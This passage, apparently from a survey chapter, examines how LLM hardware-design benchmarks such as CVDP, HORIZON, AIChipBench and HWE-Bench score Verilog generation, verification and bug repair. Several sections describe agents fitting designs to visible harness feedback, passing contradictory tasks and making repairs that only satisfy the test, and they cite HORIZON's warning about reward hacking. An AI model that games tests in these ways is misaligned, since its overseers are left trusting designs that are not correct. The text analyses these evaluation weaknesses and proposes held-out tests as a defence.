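The hard part is estimating *f*. Results with planted faults suggest that it is about 26% for CVDP and 7% for ChipBench, but models' errors differ from planted ones. A first draft is often wrong in several places, which makes it easier to reject. An agent that repairs its code until it passes the tests removes only the errors that the tests can detect. ChipArc passed 73 (97%) of CVDP's 75 tasks in large repositories. At least 12 of those 73 designs were functionally wrong, and another wasted clock cycles. At most 61 of the 75 tasks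 (81%) therefore had a functionally correct solution.

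## How attempts, tools and test feedback change a score

The language model inside ChipArc passed 60% of 302 CVDP problems with its first drafts, and 95% after the benchmark's harness had checked its revisions. Both scores are accurate, but to interpret such a score, you need to know how many attempts the system had, which problems its developers counted, what tools it could run, and whether it saw results from the tests that later graded it.

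### Several attempts at the same task

If attempts at task *i* are independent and each succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, then all *k* fail with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*. Averaging the chance of at least one pass over *N* tasks gives pass@k:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass@1 on CVDP was 34% in 2025. If it had a 34% chance on every problem, five attempts would all fail 0.66^5 = 12.5% of the time, and pass@5 would be 87%. But a model that always solves the same 34% of the problems and never solves the others has the same pass@1, and its pass@5 is still 34%. Mixtures fall in between:

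| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 34% on every task | 34% | 87% |
| 100% on a quarter of the tasks, 20% on another 45%, zero on the rest | 34% | 55% |
| 100% on 34% of the tasks, zero on the rest | 34% | 34% |

Real systems tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. The RTL-Interact model has a pass@1 of 48.7% on CVDP. If every problem were equally hard for it and its attempts were independent, its pass@5 would be 96%, but it was 68.9%. In *AIChipBench*, agents design hardware that runs language models. Each of four agents attempted 16 task instances three times, and in 26 of the 64 agent-task pairs, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Agents succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of this kind. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, about 46 pairs would have had mixed results.

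Evaluators don't know *pᵢ*, so they estimate pass@k from *n* attempts at each task, of which *cᵢ* passed:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\binom{n-c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The ratio is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. Pinckney and colleagues ran five attempts per problem, so their pass@5 is the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

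A high pass@5 helps an engineer only if some check can pick out a correct design from the five. More attempts also give wrong designs more chances to pass. If a harness accepts 5% of wrong designs and a system submits 20 wrong designs with unrelated errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

Papers also use these names loosely. *ChipCraftBrain* reports a "pass@1" of 94.7% on CVDP for a system that gets up to five rounds of error feedback on each problem. It calls this directly comparable with the score of NVIDIA's ACE-RTL agent, for which a problem counts as solved if any of five runs solves it, with up to 30 rounds in each run. Five runs combined this way solve at least as many problems as an average run, so the comparison favours ACE-RTL. *ChipCraftBrain*'s headline score on VerilogEval, 98.7%, is the best of seven runs, which averaged 97.2%.

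### Which problems a CVDP score covers

A single pass rate over all 783 CVDP problems would make little sense, because the comprehension problems are scored differently. Research groups therefore choose subsets, which vary from group to group.

The 34% that Pinckney and colleagues reported covers the 494 single-turn problems that ask for code. *ChipCraftBrain* uses 302 of these, in five categories: code completion, specification to RTL, modification, improvement and debugging. It leaves out the stimulus, checker and assertion problems, as well as the agent and comprehension problems. The paper explains this selection but wrongly gives 33.56% as the best earlier result on "the same 302-problem subset". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on those five categories average about 43%, so ChipCraftBrain's lead is about 52 points instead of 61.

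Zhao (2026), in *Arch*, tested a new hardware description language on 287 of the 302 problems, leaving out 15 that he calls a poor fit. The prompts for those 15 ask for a bug fix in existing code, for preserving an existing design, or for a structural goal such as a minimum number of gates. Eleven of them are code-modification problems, a fifth of that category. He kept most of the debugging problems but treated nearly all of them as specifications for a new design, which is a different task from finding a fault in somebody else's code. All 287 passed. He presents this as a test of the language and its compiler, not of a model.

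The number 336 comes from *David vs. Goliath*, a study of small models in an agent system by Shankar, Pandey and colleagues (2025). They give 336 as the size of CVDP, list 428 problems they used (305 for code generation and 123 for comprehension), and report code results on 342 tests. The 342 seems to be the usual 302 problems with the 40 code-improvement problems counted twice, since the outcomes in that category add up to 80. They left out the verification categories, and also the agent problems, because even the strongest models did badly on those, which would have hidden the effect of the agent system.

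Shankar and colleagues' results differ from earlier ones even on the same problems. In their tests, a model they call o4-mini passed 17% of the code-completion problems in single attempts, while Pinckney and colleagues measured 35% for o4-mini. The two models may have been different, because Shankar and colleagues also call theirs GPT-4o-mini in one place.

The table compares these scores with two that the next parts of this section explain.

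| Source | CVDP problems counted | Feedback before the final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinckney and colleagues, best model | 494 single-turn code problems | None | 34% |
| *ChipCraftBrain* | 302, without verification code | Up to five rounds | 94.7% |
| Zhao | 287, without verification code and 15 others | Repairs until all passed | 100% |
| Shankar and colleagues, small models with agents | 302, scored as 342 tests | Up to five rounds | 0% to 51%, by category |
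| *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, best model with tools | 92 agent problems | The agent's own compiling and simulation | 48% |
| *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* | About 511 in nine categories | Harness output, for up to 82 rounds | 100% |

### Agents that run their own tools

Unlike a model that answers once, an agent can check whether its code works. Given the specification of the four-entry queue, it might write the module, compile it, read an error about an undeclared signal and fix the line. It could then write a small testbench, simulate the queue, notice a missing value and revise the code. In CVDP's agent format, the agent works this way in a small repository but can't see the harness that grades the result, so it learns only what its own tests reveal. If its testbench never makes the receiver stall, the agent will submit the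 queue with the two-bit counter.

A New York University team published the first CVDP results in this format in March 2026. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* describes a simple agent with shell commands, a Verilog compiler and a simulator. The team ran five models on the single-turn problems, and on the agent problems with and without tools. The published percentages are consistent with 302 single-turn and 92 agent problems.

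| Model | Single-turn problems | Agent problems, no tools | Agent problems, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 59% | 47% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 37% | 43% |
| GPT Codex-5.3 | 50% | 42% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 34% | 22% |
| MiniMax | 33% | 24% | 24% |

Only the last two columns show the effect of tools, because the first column covers different problems. Two models did better with tools, two did worse and one stayed about the same. With tools, the model also had to find the relevant files itself and submit its answer by editing them with shell commands, and 39% of Kimi K2.5's runs crashed.

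The team then rewrote the instructions so that the agent had to read every file, write a plan, make the planned edits and run its checks before declaring itself finished. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 42% to 48%, matching its score without tools. Kimi K2.5 rose from 22% to 25%, still well below its score without tools. GLM-4.7 crashed less than half as often but solved one problem fewer, so crashes were not limiting its score. Adding a code-style checker and a synthesis tool made little difference. The paper concludes that the bottleneck was the models' reasoning about Verilog.

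Simulation seems to have helped, but the evidence is indirect. With the new instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had simulated its design in 64% of its successful runs and 41% of its failed ones. That may be partly because easier tasks are also easier to simulate. Under the original instructions, GLM-4.7 simulated in 97% of its runs and Gemini in 18%, yet GLM-4.7 solved fewer problems. In one task, Gemini printed so many lines of simulation results that the next request exceeded the model's million-token limit and the run ended.

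The study also splits results by CVDP's difficulty labels, which Pinckney and colleagues had not done. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 49% of medium and 51% of hard problems, and GLM-4.7 passed 43% and 28%. But the split puts GLM-4.7 at 43.5% overall, while the main comparison puts it at 28.3% with the same agent. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the split is weak evidence about whether the labels track difficulty.

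### HORIZON: the grading test as a guide

Unlike these agents, ChipArc had feedback from the official harness. HORIZON, an NVIDIA system from June 2026, shows how much that kind of feedback can raise a score. Three of HORIZON's four developers also worked on CVDP.

*Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* describes a system in which a person first writes a file with the goal, background knowledge, a way to evaluate the work and a condition for accepting it. One agent turns the file into a working repository. Another agent, running on GPT-5.3, then edits the code and runs the evaluation. If the result meets the condition, the system saves it as an accepted version. Otherwise, the system logs the failure and the agent tries again without human intervention.

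In its benchmark runs, HORIZON evaluated each attempt with the suite's own harness and counted a task as finished when the harness passed. The agent could read the simulator's messages, the logs and the traces of failed tests. Under CVDP's rules, a model never sees the harness, but HORIZON's agent saw what the harness printed after every attempt.

| Suite or CVDP category | Passed after first iteration | Iterations to finish |
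|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 86.2% | 2 |
| RTLLM v2 | 78.0% | 2 |
| ChipBench, module writing | 20.0% | 5 |
| CVDP: assertions | 79.1% | 1 |
| CVDP: testbench stimulus | 47.8% | 32 |
| CVDP: debugging | 25.7% | 13 |
| CVDP: specification to RTL | 19.2% | 24 |
| CVDP: code modification | 10.9% | 36 |
| CVDP: reuse of modules | 9.1% | 14 |
| CVDP: testbench checkers | 3.8% | 19 |
| CVDP: code completion | 3.2% | 82 |
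| CVDP: code improvement | 0.0% | 24 |

Across all the tasks, the pass rate rose from 47.8% after the first iteration to 100%. This 52-point rise doesn't measure the gain from feedback, because the starting figure is not a pass@1. The agent knew it would get more chances and could leave the debugging for later. On code completion, it passed 3.2% of problems in its first iteration, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed 34% of them in single attempts a year earlier. The 47.8% also depends on the mix of tasks. The published rates fit a total of 918 tasks, of which 312 would be VerilogEval's 156 problems in both of its formats.

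The 100% includes the faulty ChipBench task, whose specification and harness disagree. HORIZON never passed it, but the team counted it as resolved. Without that decision, the ChipBench score would be 44 of 45, or 97.8%. The decision is reasonable for that task, but the team checked for harness errors only in the one failure, not in the passes, so the correction could only raise the score.

Some of those passes may have been undeserved. The audit by Li and colleagues in the previous section found nine tasks in VerilogEval, RTLLM and ChipBench whose prompt contradicts the testbench. HORIZON failed only one task in those three suites. If it ran the same versions of the tasks, it passed at least eight of the nine, which required departing from the written specification. An agent that reads the failure messages can do this without intending to cheat, because the messages reveal the outputs the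 harness checks for.

So the result shows that an agent with enough feedback can get the harness to accept a design for almost any of these tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that the designs are correct. HORIZON also stopped work on each task at the first pass. In the stimulus category, for instance, its tests covered 97.9% of the designs on average when the pass rate reached 100%, and the agent did not have to cover the rest.

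The HORIZON paper warns that an agent may fit its code to the observed failures, to fixed tests or to quirks of the evaluator, which it calls "over-solving" or reward hacking. It says existing benchmarks generally have no way to detect this. It proposes giving the agent useful feedback during repair but reserving hidden random tests, independent reference models or formal checks for the final score. SWE-bench, a software benchmark, already withholds its final tests until the agent has submitted its work.

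The developers also name speed as a limit. Simulating a small module is quick, so an agent can run dozens of iterations. If the feedback came from synthesis, placement and routing, each round could take days or weeks. Even with fast simulation, the whole run used about 210 million tokens, though the model provider had stored 91% of them from earlier requests, which makes them cheaper. The developers recommend reporting token use alongside the pass rate.

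#### Feedback through the developers

Developers can also use benchmark results to improve a system by hand. *ChipCraftBrain* adds written advice to a prompt when the specification matches one of 59 patterns. Its developer compiled the patterns and advice while diagnosing failures on VerilogEval, CVDP and ChipBench. Some of the advice addresses particular blocks that the model kept getting wrong, such as decoders for Sony infrared remote controls. The paper argues that most of the advice is general, but concedes that only tests on unseen specifications could establish how well it carries over. The system scored 33.3% on ChipBench and 94.7% on CVDP, but this gap doesn't establish how well the advice carries over, because ChipBench's modules are also larger.

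Zhao likewise classified each CVDP failure as a compiler bug, a missing language feature, an error in the design or a problem with the test runner, and fixed it. By early April 2026, 133 of the 191 modules he could test had passed. New arithmetic operators then made six failing problems pass. This is a sensible way to develop a language, but because the 287 problems guided the development, they can no longer serve as an independent test of the result.

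### AIChipBench: errors that hide in stored state

*AIChipBench*, from November 2026, separates feedback from scoring, as HORIZON's developers recommend. Agents get detailed feedback from public tests, but a design counts only if it passes held-out tests that the agents never see.

The task is to build a decoder, the circuit that runs a language model. At each step, a decoder reads one token, scores every token that could come next, and updates the state, which is the set of stored values that later steps will reuse. The state includes a cache of results from earlier tokens. A mistake in the state can leave the current output correct but make a later one wrong.

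The paper gives an example that resembles the stall bugs in the first section. A cache that stores a result before the next module accepts it can store the same result again while that module is busy, leaving an extra entry. The researchers built a small decoder with this defect. Its stored state was wrong from the second transfer, its scores from the fifth, and its chosen tokens from the sixth, so a test that compared only the first five tokens would have missed the defect.

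To catch such errors, the researchers wrote a reference program for each decoder in exact integer arithmetic. The program specifies the outputs and every stored value after each step. An agent can query the program but not read its code. The agent writes RTL, runs the public tests, and submits a design before reaching a limit on time, tool calls or output tokens. For one 24-layer decoder, the limits were 12 hours, 420 tool calls and 260,000 tokens, and one full round of tests and synthesis took 162 minutes.

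The benchmark then freezes the design and grades a separate copy. The design must pass the public tests again, with checks on stored state included regardless of what the agent saw earlier. It must also pass synthesis and held-out tests with new weights and token sequences, resets during activity and slow memory. Most tasks add formal checks on a reduced version of the controller.

Four agents, using GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, made 9,136 attempts. On the main set of 12 tasks, between 48% and 61% of each agent's attempts ended in an accepted design. About a quarter reached a limit before submitting anything, and these count as failures.

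These rates depend heavily on the agent's starting point, its budget, and how long the design must stay correct. On the four decoders that agents tried from both starting points, they succeeded in 408 of 704 attempts when they adapted a working accelerator, and in 239 when they started from little more than the interfaces. In a separate experiment with a small decoder, the acceptance rate was 87.5% when the design had to stay correct for one step and 39.9% when it had to stay correct for 16. Raising all the budget limits by half increased the 16-step rate to 58.7%.

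#### Three kinds of feedback

The most informative experiment varied only the feedback the agent got from the public tests. It used the same instances of three tasks under each setting, so differences in difficulty could not explain the results. The weakest feedback reported only wrong outputs. A middle setting also reported that the stored state was wrong, but not where. The fullest feedback identified the first wrong value and its location, and gave the expected and actual numbers.

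| Public tests report | Designs accepted, of 384 attempts |
|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 144 (38%) |
| Also that stored state is wrong | 208 (54%) |
| Also the first wrong stored value | 295 (77%) |

Every agent scored 25 to 47 points higher on every task with the fullest feedback than with the weakest. Total working time was nearly the same, so the time per accepted design, counting failed attempts, fell from 13.4 to 6.5 agent-hours.

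More specific test feedback helped mostly at the repair stage. Among attempts with an error in stored state, agents found the error in 142 of 169 cases when the tests reported only that state was wrong, and in 151 of 166 when the tests located it. They repaired it in 87 and 123 of those cases, respectively. In the small decoder with the cache defect, the full feedback showed that the cache held four valid entries after the second transfer instead of two. Output-only feedback listed four scores after the fifth transfer, two of them off by one. One agent found the same one-line fix from either message, but the full feedback points much more directly to the faulty line.

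These agents had more detailed feedback than HORIZON's, but their final grade was still informative because it came from tests that weren't used for feedback. HORIZON's 100% is weak evidence because the same tests were used to guide and grade the work.

#### What the hidden tests caught, and what they missed

On the main tasks, 148 designs passed every public test but failed final acceptance, 115 of them on the held-out tests. Another 1,016 designs were accepted, so about one in eight designs that passed the public tests failed. The failure rate was higher when agents could see only outputs. Of the 219 designs that passed every check visible to the agent, 75 failed, or about a third.

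The researchers also planted defects in working designs. The public tests alone rejected 6 of the 60 defective designs, while the complete evaluation rejected 55. The other five passed, so even accepted designs needed closer review.

In a retest, 144 frozen designs for three of the decoders, 69 of them previously accepted, were each run on 32 new sequences. The sequences combined eight token prefixes with four conditions: unchanged, starting at a later cache position, after a reset during activity, and with a slow memory. Of the 69 accepted designs, 45 failed at least one sequence within the 32 steps that their original tests had required. The reference designs made no errors.

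Of the 69 accepted designs, 45 failed at least one new sequence, which can sound worse than it is because together the designs got 2,123 of 2,208 sequences exactly right. If the 3.8% error rate per sequence were spread evenly over the designs, about 72% of them would fail at least once in 32 tries, close to the 65% that did. With only four new sequences each, about 15% would have failed. The share of designs that fail a recheck therefore depends strongly on how many new tests it contains. For a chip, though, the share of designs that fail is the more relevant figure, because a decoder that goes wrong on one sequence in 26 is defective.

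Of the 85 failing sequences, 29 involved slow memory, 28 a reset during activity and 19 a later cache position. The other nine failed on a new prefix alone. The held-out tests had included all of these conditions, but too few cases of each. In 17 of the 85, only the stored state was wrong, so a test of the outputs over the same 32 steps would have missed them. Testing outputs for 48 steps would have caught all 17, so a longer test can partly make up for not checking the stored state.

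The study covers one family of hardware, and the agents filled in a fixed module structure. Its developers say nobody has tested whether feedback on stored state helps as much with other kinds of circuits.

### The engineer's own loop

HORIZON's developers argue that its feedback is realistic because engineers also read logs and counterexamples while they debug. That is true of the repair stage, but HORIZON differs from real engineering in who writes the tests and what happens after they pass.

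An engineer seldom receives a finished test program that defines the right answer. The designer or a colleague writes the tests from the same specification, and those tests may contain the same misreading as the design, as the designer of the storage controller in the first section suspected his did. After a clean run, the team goes on to random tests, formal checks and tests of the whole chip, and customers later supply inputs that nobody tried. HORIZON's loop resembles this process but stops at the first clean run. The New York University agents were closer to a designer's position because they relied on tests they wrote themselves and could not see the final judgement, and the best of them solved fewer than half of the problems.

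*AIChipBench* comes closer in another way, because its final tests were separate from the ones the agents debugged against. But its fullest feedback depends on a program that supplies the correct stored values after every transfer. A team building hardware for fixed arithmetic may well have such a program, since the arithmetic comes from existing software. For many other blocks, the designer chooses what values to store. One engineer might build the four-entry queue from the first section with a counter, while another might compare two slightly wider position registers instead. Both queues could be correct, but no outside program could supply the right internal values for either without information about how it was built. When debugging such a block, the engineer, like the agent, often has only wrong outputs to work from, along with any internal checks they wrote themselves.

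## How verification and debugging tasks are scored

Benchmarks that ask a model to write verification code need a different grading method from those that ask for designs. A wrong design usually produces a wrong output, but a testbench that checks nothing and a thorough one both report no errors on a correct design. A grader can tell them apart only by running them on designs known to be wrong. Many suites skip that step and accept tests that compile, reach a certain coverage, or hold for the correct design.

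Wan, Wong and colleagues, in *FIXME* (2026), divided verification into five subsets with 747 tasks in all:

| Subset | Tasks | What the model does | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification comprehension | 149 | Answers multiple-choice and true/false questions | Share of correct answers |
| Reference models | 111 | Writes a program that predicts a design's outputs | Syntax and function |
| Testbenches | 158 | Writes a testbench | Syntax, function and coverage |
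| Assertions | 61 | Writes SystemVerilog assertions | Syntax and function |
| Bug repair | 268 | Fixes a planted fault | Whether the design passes afterwards |

The tasks come from public designs that already had a working testbench. Wan and colleagues found only about 7,000 of these among more than a million public modules. Ten models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, had five attempts at each task. Even so, no model passed half the tasks in any subset except the comprehension questions.

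### Reading the specification

When a model writes a wrong circuit, it may have misread the specification or written poor Verilog, and a failed simulation doesn't show which. *SpecRead* (Huang and Liu, 2026) tests reading alone, with 383 questions about ten blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Of these, 58 ask for a fact stated in the text and 58 require facts from two or more sections. In another 171, a script has altered the specification, for example by changing a number or deleting a condition, and the model must find the contradiction. In the last 96, the model must find the line of RTL that breaks the specification.

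The suite also tests whether a model recognises when nothing is wrong, using 41 sound specification passages that look suspicious and 41 unmodified pieces of RTL. Ministral-3B, a small model, found the right place in 66% of the faulty RTL, but it also reported a violation in all 41 correct pieces, even when told that the code might be fully compliant. Its verdicts on whether RTL contained a violation were therefore no better than chance. It also raised false alarms on 21 of the 41 sound specification passages.

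The grade can also be too harsh. Full credit for a contradiction requires the model to name the type of fault, and nobody has independently checked the labels. Ministral-3B pointed to roughly the right place in 28 of the 37 passages with a deleted condition but never got full credit. Its overall score was 33.7%. Huang and Liu ran the full set on only this model, so the result is weak evidence about stronger ones. However, the commercial models in *RTLReviewBench* also tended to reject correct code.

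### Stimulus

Good stimulus exercises every situation in the test plan. In CVDP's stimulus category, the model gets a test plan and writes inputs for the design, but no logic to check the outputs. An answer passes if its coverage clears a threshold, according to *TB or Not TB* (2025), which describes a model trained for this task.

CVDP measures code coverage here and has no list of planned situations to check the inputs against. For the four-entry queue in the first section, inputs could run every line and get full marks without filling the queue. For this reason, *TB or Not TB* added branch coverage and functional coverage, the share of planned situations that occurred, to its evaluation.

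Even perfect coverage of both kinds would leave the design unchecked, because a stimulus answer contains no checks. A pass in this category is evidence only that a model can write the stimulus half of a testbench. In FIXME, where models wrote whole testbenches, line coverage and toggle coverage (the share of signal bits that switched during the run) both stayed below 50%.

### Checkers and reference models

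A good checker accepts every correct design and rejects faulty ones, but a checker's failure to reject a faulty design can be hard to see. For example, a careless checker for the queue might compare `out_data` with the design's own `mem[rd]`. The design defines `out_data` as `mem[rd]`, so the two always match, even in the version with the two-bit counter that loses four values.

AutoBench, an early system for generating testbenches, introduced a two-part grade. According to Liu and colleagues, the grader checks that the testbench compiles and works correctly, then measures how well it detects planted faults.

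*DVBench* applies this method to complete UVM environments. An agent receives a specification and a list of the design's ports, and writes the feature list, the test plan and the whole testbench. To succeed, the testbench must compile, accept the correct design, reach sufficient coverage and detect planted faults. Experts prepared ten faulty versions for each of the 95 tasks. For example, one faulty queue drops a value if it is identical to the previous one, so a testbench that sends 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on would never detect this fault, whatever its coverage.

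The best agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 20 of the 95 tasks (21%) in November 2026. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 16 (17%). High coverage often came with poor fault detection. Many failures also began in the plan, which a language model grades separately. For each required behaviour, the model scores the setup, the stimulus, the expected result, the sampling time and the check, and keeps the lowest of the five scores. A plan that triggers a behaviour but never checks it therefore scores zero for that behaviour.

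The task is easier than real work in one respect. The agent cannot read the correct RTL but can simulate it, so if its checker disagrees with that RTL, the checker is wrong. An engineer usually has only the design under test, so a disagreement could come from a bug in either the design or the checker.

Many checkers get their expected values from a reference model. A correct reference model predicts the right output for every legal input, but a grader tries only some inputs, so the score depends on which ones. In FIXME, Wan and colleagues found that the testbenches that came with the public designs missed roughly 30% of the errors in AI-written reference models. Experts then improved the testbenches, which exposed those errors and lowered GPT-4.1's pass rate by about 27%. ChipBench tested reference models on more than 1,000 random inputs, and the scores were low, at most 16%.

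DVBench grades the reference model separately from the testbench that contains it. The grader feeds the model random inputs from three fixed seeds, plus specific cases such as resets and boundary values, and accepts no mismatch with the correct design. Otherwise, an agent that chooses its own inputs could pass with a wrong model if none of those inputs made the model fail.

### Assertions

A good assertion is true of every correct design and false for some plausible wrong ones. Suppose a circuit must answer each request, a rising `req` signal, by raising `ack` within four cycles. Here are two attempts:

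```verilog
// Empty: the condition can never hold
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
  $rose(req) && $past(req) |-> ##[1:4] ack);

// Useful: an answer must follow within four cycles
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
  $rose(req) |-> ##[1:4] ack);
```

The part before `|->` is the condition, and the part after it must hold whenever the condition does. `$rose(req)` means that `req` was low in the previous cycle and is high now, while `$past(req)` means that it was high in the previous cycle. They can't both be true, so the first assertion never tests anything. A formal tool will prove it even for a circuit that never raises `ack`, which engineers call a vacuous proof. The second assertion fails for that circuit and for one that answers in the fifth cycle. It passes for a circuit whose `ack` is always high, so an engineer would add another assertion that forbids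 an answer without a request.

A grader that counts proven assertions gives both attempts full marks. Liu and colleagues describe one remedy, a system called LASSO that uses nine theorems to discard vacuous assertions before they enter its training data.

#### FVEval

*FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal tool to check whether a model's assertion is logically equivalent to a reference assertion. In 79 tasks, the model receives a testbench for a common block, such as a queue or an arbiter, and a sentence describing a property that an expert has written as an assertion. Another 300 tasks use randomly generated assertions with descriptions written by a language model. GPT-4o scored best on the 79 expert tasks, where 91% of its assertions had valid syntax and 46% were equivalent to the reference. Textual similarity to the reference was almost unrelated to equivalence, so it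 is a poor substitute where no formal tool is available.

Kang and colleagues also gave partial credit if either assertion implied the other, which raised GPT-4o's score to 58%. This seems fair when the sentence is ambiguous, but it can reward an assertion that checks nothing. In one task, a write to a queue had to lead eventually to a read. GPT-4o wrote `wr_push |-> ##[1:$] rd_pop`, which sets no limit on the wait. Under SystemVerilog's default rules, such an assertion fails only if some finite stretch of time rules out a later read. That can't happen, so the assertion is true of every circuit. It earned partial credit because any statement implies one that is always true.

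The third part of FVEval has 192 generated designs. The model sees only the RTL and proposes the assertion that it considers most important. There is no reference assertion to compare against, so any assertion that the tool can prove counts as correct. For one state machine, the tool rejected GPT-4o's attempt to describe how the inputs determine the next state. In another attempt, GPT-4o asserted only that the machine leaves state 2 for one of the other three states. This passed, but it would also hold if the designer had mixed up the three exits. Given five attempts per design, GPT-4o passed 90% of the state machines. A deeper problem with the format is that an assertion that accurately describes the RTL will describe its bugs as correct behaviour.

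#### AssertLLM2

*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well proven assertions catch faults. The suite has 83 open-source designs averaging about 2,900 lines, each with a cleaned-up specification, a correct version and 20 versions with one planted fault each. An equivalence checker removed faults that did not change the design's behaviour. In the main setting, the model sees only the specification. The grader keeps the assertions that it can prove for the correct design and counts how many of the 20 faulty versions violate at least one of them.

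These are averages over three runs. Logic coverage is how much of the design could influence the signals in the assertions, and proof coverage is how much of it the proofs needed.

| Model | Valid syntax | Proven, of valid assertions | Logic coverage | Proof coverage | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 21 of 38 | 66% | 23% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 22 of 30 | 62% | 22% | 10.2% |
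| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 13 of 20 | 62% | 20% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 13 of 22 | 59% | 17% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 78% | 8 of 18 | 55% | 13% | 6.8% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 89% | 5 of 13 | 37% | 9% | 5.1% |

A suite that stopped at syntax and proofs would make the leading models look competent, yet they caught about two faults in 20. The gap between the two coverage columns explains part of this. An assertion that at most one bit of a signal is high can have a large part of the circuit upstream of it, while its proof depends only on the last few gates. Combining all three runs helped, but the best result was still only 18.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The paper's text puts the peak in the high twenties, which its own results don't support.)

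The table also omits the work of investigating failed assertions. On an average design, 17 of Claude's 38 valid assertions were either false for the correct design or beyond what the tool could prove in the time allowed. The benchmark can discard them because it has a correct design. An engineer without one would have to find out for each failure whether the assertion or the design was wrong. The planted faults are also small, local edits, which Wu and colleagues treat as a lower-bound proxy for an assertion's value.

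### Why CVDP's verification scores were so low, and where they are now

In 2025, models scored lowest on CVDP's verification problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 6% of the single-turn checker problems, and no model passed more than 11%. Many failures came from broken or incomplete code rather than poor ideas about testing. Pinckney and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into groups. The largest group was syntax errors and unmatched code blocks for Claude's checkers, and wrong timing and syntax for its assertions. For GPT-4.1's stimulus, the largest group was truncated code and missing tasks, at 69% of failures.

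A shortage of training data is a plausible cause, since few public designs have a testbench. The tasks are also longer. A model asked for a checker may also have to write the stimulus, and its code must compile, sample the outputs in the right cycle and compare them with the correct values, so it can fail in more ways than a short module can.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 6% pass rate on checker problems is uncertain. In the main results, it scored 6% both before and after filtering. But when Pinckney and colleagues ran each problem once on the unfiltered set for their failure analysis, it failed 78 of 101 checker problems, a pass rate of 23%. The gap is too large to be chance, and the paper does not explain it. Claude was weak at checkers either way, but the exact figure should carry little weight.

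Recent agents have closed most of the gap. NVIDIA's ACE-RTL averaged 97.1% over nine categories, so it passed at least about 74% of the checkers, even if all its failures were in that category. HORIZON passed 100% of them, but it used the harness's output as a guide.

The meaning of those passes depends on the grading rules, which Pinckney and colleagues do not spell out for each category. Wu and colleagues list CVDP's assertion problems as graded on syntax alone. If that is right, the empty `req` assertion above would pass, and a high score would show only that a model can write syntactically valid assertions. Syntax-only grading would also fit HORIZON's first pass, in which assertions were by far the easiest CVDP category, at 79%. Readers can check how problems are graded by looking at the harness for a few of them before relying on a score.

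### Finding and repairing a bug

A good repair removes the cause of a failure and breaks nothing else. Suites usually grade a repair by running a test that used to fail. Suppose that test fills the queue that has the two-bit counter during a stall, then checks that every value comes out in order. One repair is to widen `count` to three bits. Another is to change `count != 4` to `count != 3`, so that the queue stops accepting data one entry early. The test then passes because nothing overflows, but the queue now has three entries and the specification requires four. The audit of ChipArc's designs found a similar problem in CVDP, where the harness accepted a repair that left the planted bug in place.

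#### Real bugs from open projects

Cui, Hou and colleagues (2026) built *HWE-Bench* from 417 fixes to bugs that engineers had made, selected from more than 30,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in six projects. An agent receives a bug report and the whole repository as it was before the fix, and has six hours to change the code.

A language model wrote a test for each bug and a cleaned-up version of the bug report. Each test had to fail on the old code and pass with the engineers' own fix. Cui and colleagues also checked that the tests did not depend on the details of that fix, so that a different correct repair could pass, and then reviewed every task by hand. However, a bug counts as resolved when its test goes from failing to passing, and the definition does not require the project's other tests to keep passing. The original fixes are also public, so models may have seen some of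 them in training.

The best of seven models, GPT-5.4, resolved 295 of the 417 bugs (70.7%), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 68.1%. Its results varied widely by project:

| Project | Type of design | Lines of code | Tasks | Resolved by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVA6 | Processor core | 403,000 | 35 | 97% |
| Caliptra | Security block | 364,000 | 16 | 94% |
| Ibex | Processor core | 551,000 | 35 | 91% |
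| XiangShan | High-performance processor | 117,000 | 54 | 69% |
| OpenTitan | Complete security chip | 1,540,000 | 245 | 64% |
| Rocket Chip | Generator of whole chips | 47,000 | 32 | 63% |

Rocket Chip, the smallest codebase, was the hardest. Over 40% of its bugs are errors in configuration or in how modules fit together, and the symptoms of these errors often appear far from the cause. Comparisons between scores also depend on which tasks were run. The OpenTitan tasks need a commercial simulator, so a group without a licence can run only the other 172. GPT-5.4 resolved 80% of those, almost ten points above its score on the full set.

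The failures show that a repair involves more than writing Verilog. Agents often edited the file where the symptom appeared. In Ibex, for example, they changed the controller that reported an illegal instruction, when the fault was in the stage that fetched it. Others found the right place but fixed only one side of a ready/valid handshake. Some corrected the RTL but did not update the register description that has to match it, so the test kept failing. Claude Opus 4.6 seldom compiled or simulated anything, which probably explains why it missed errors that only appear at run time. Its score of 68% is surprisingly high given how little it tested.

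Cui and colleagues also report what share of the files each model edited were also changed in the engineers' own fix. GPT-5.4 had the lowest share, 0.62, compared with 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of its extra edits were to related tests, templates and configuration files, so a more thorough repair can score lower on this measure.

#### Finding the cause

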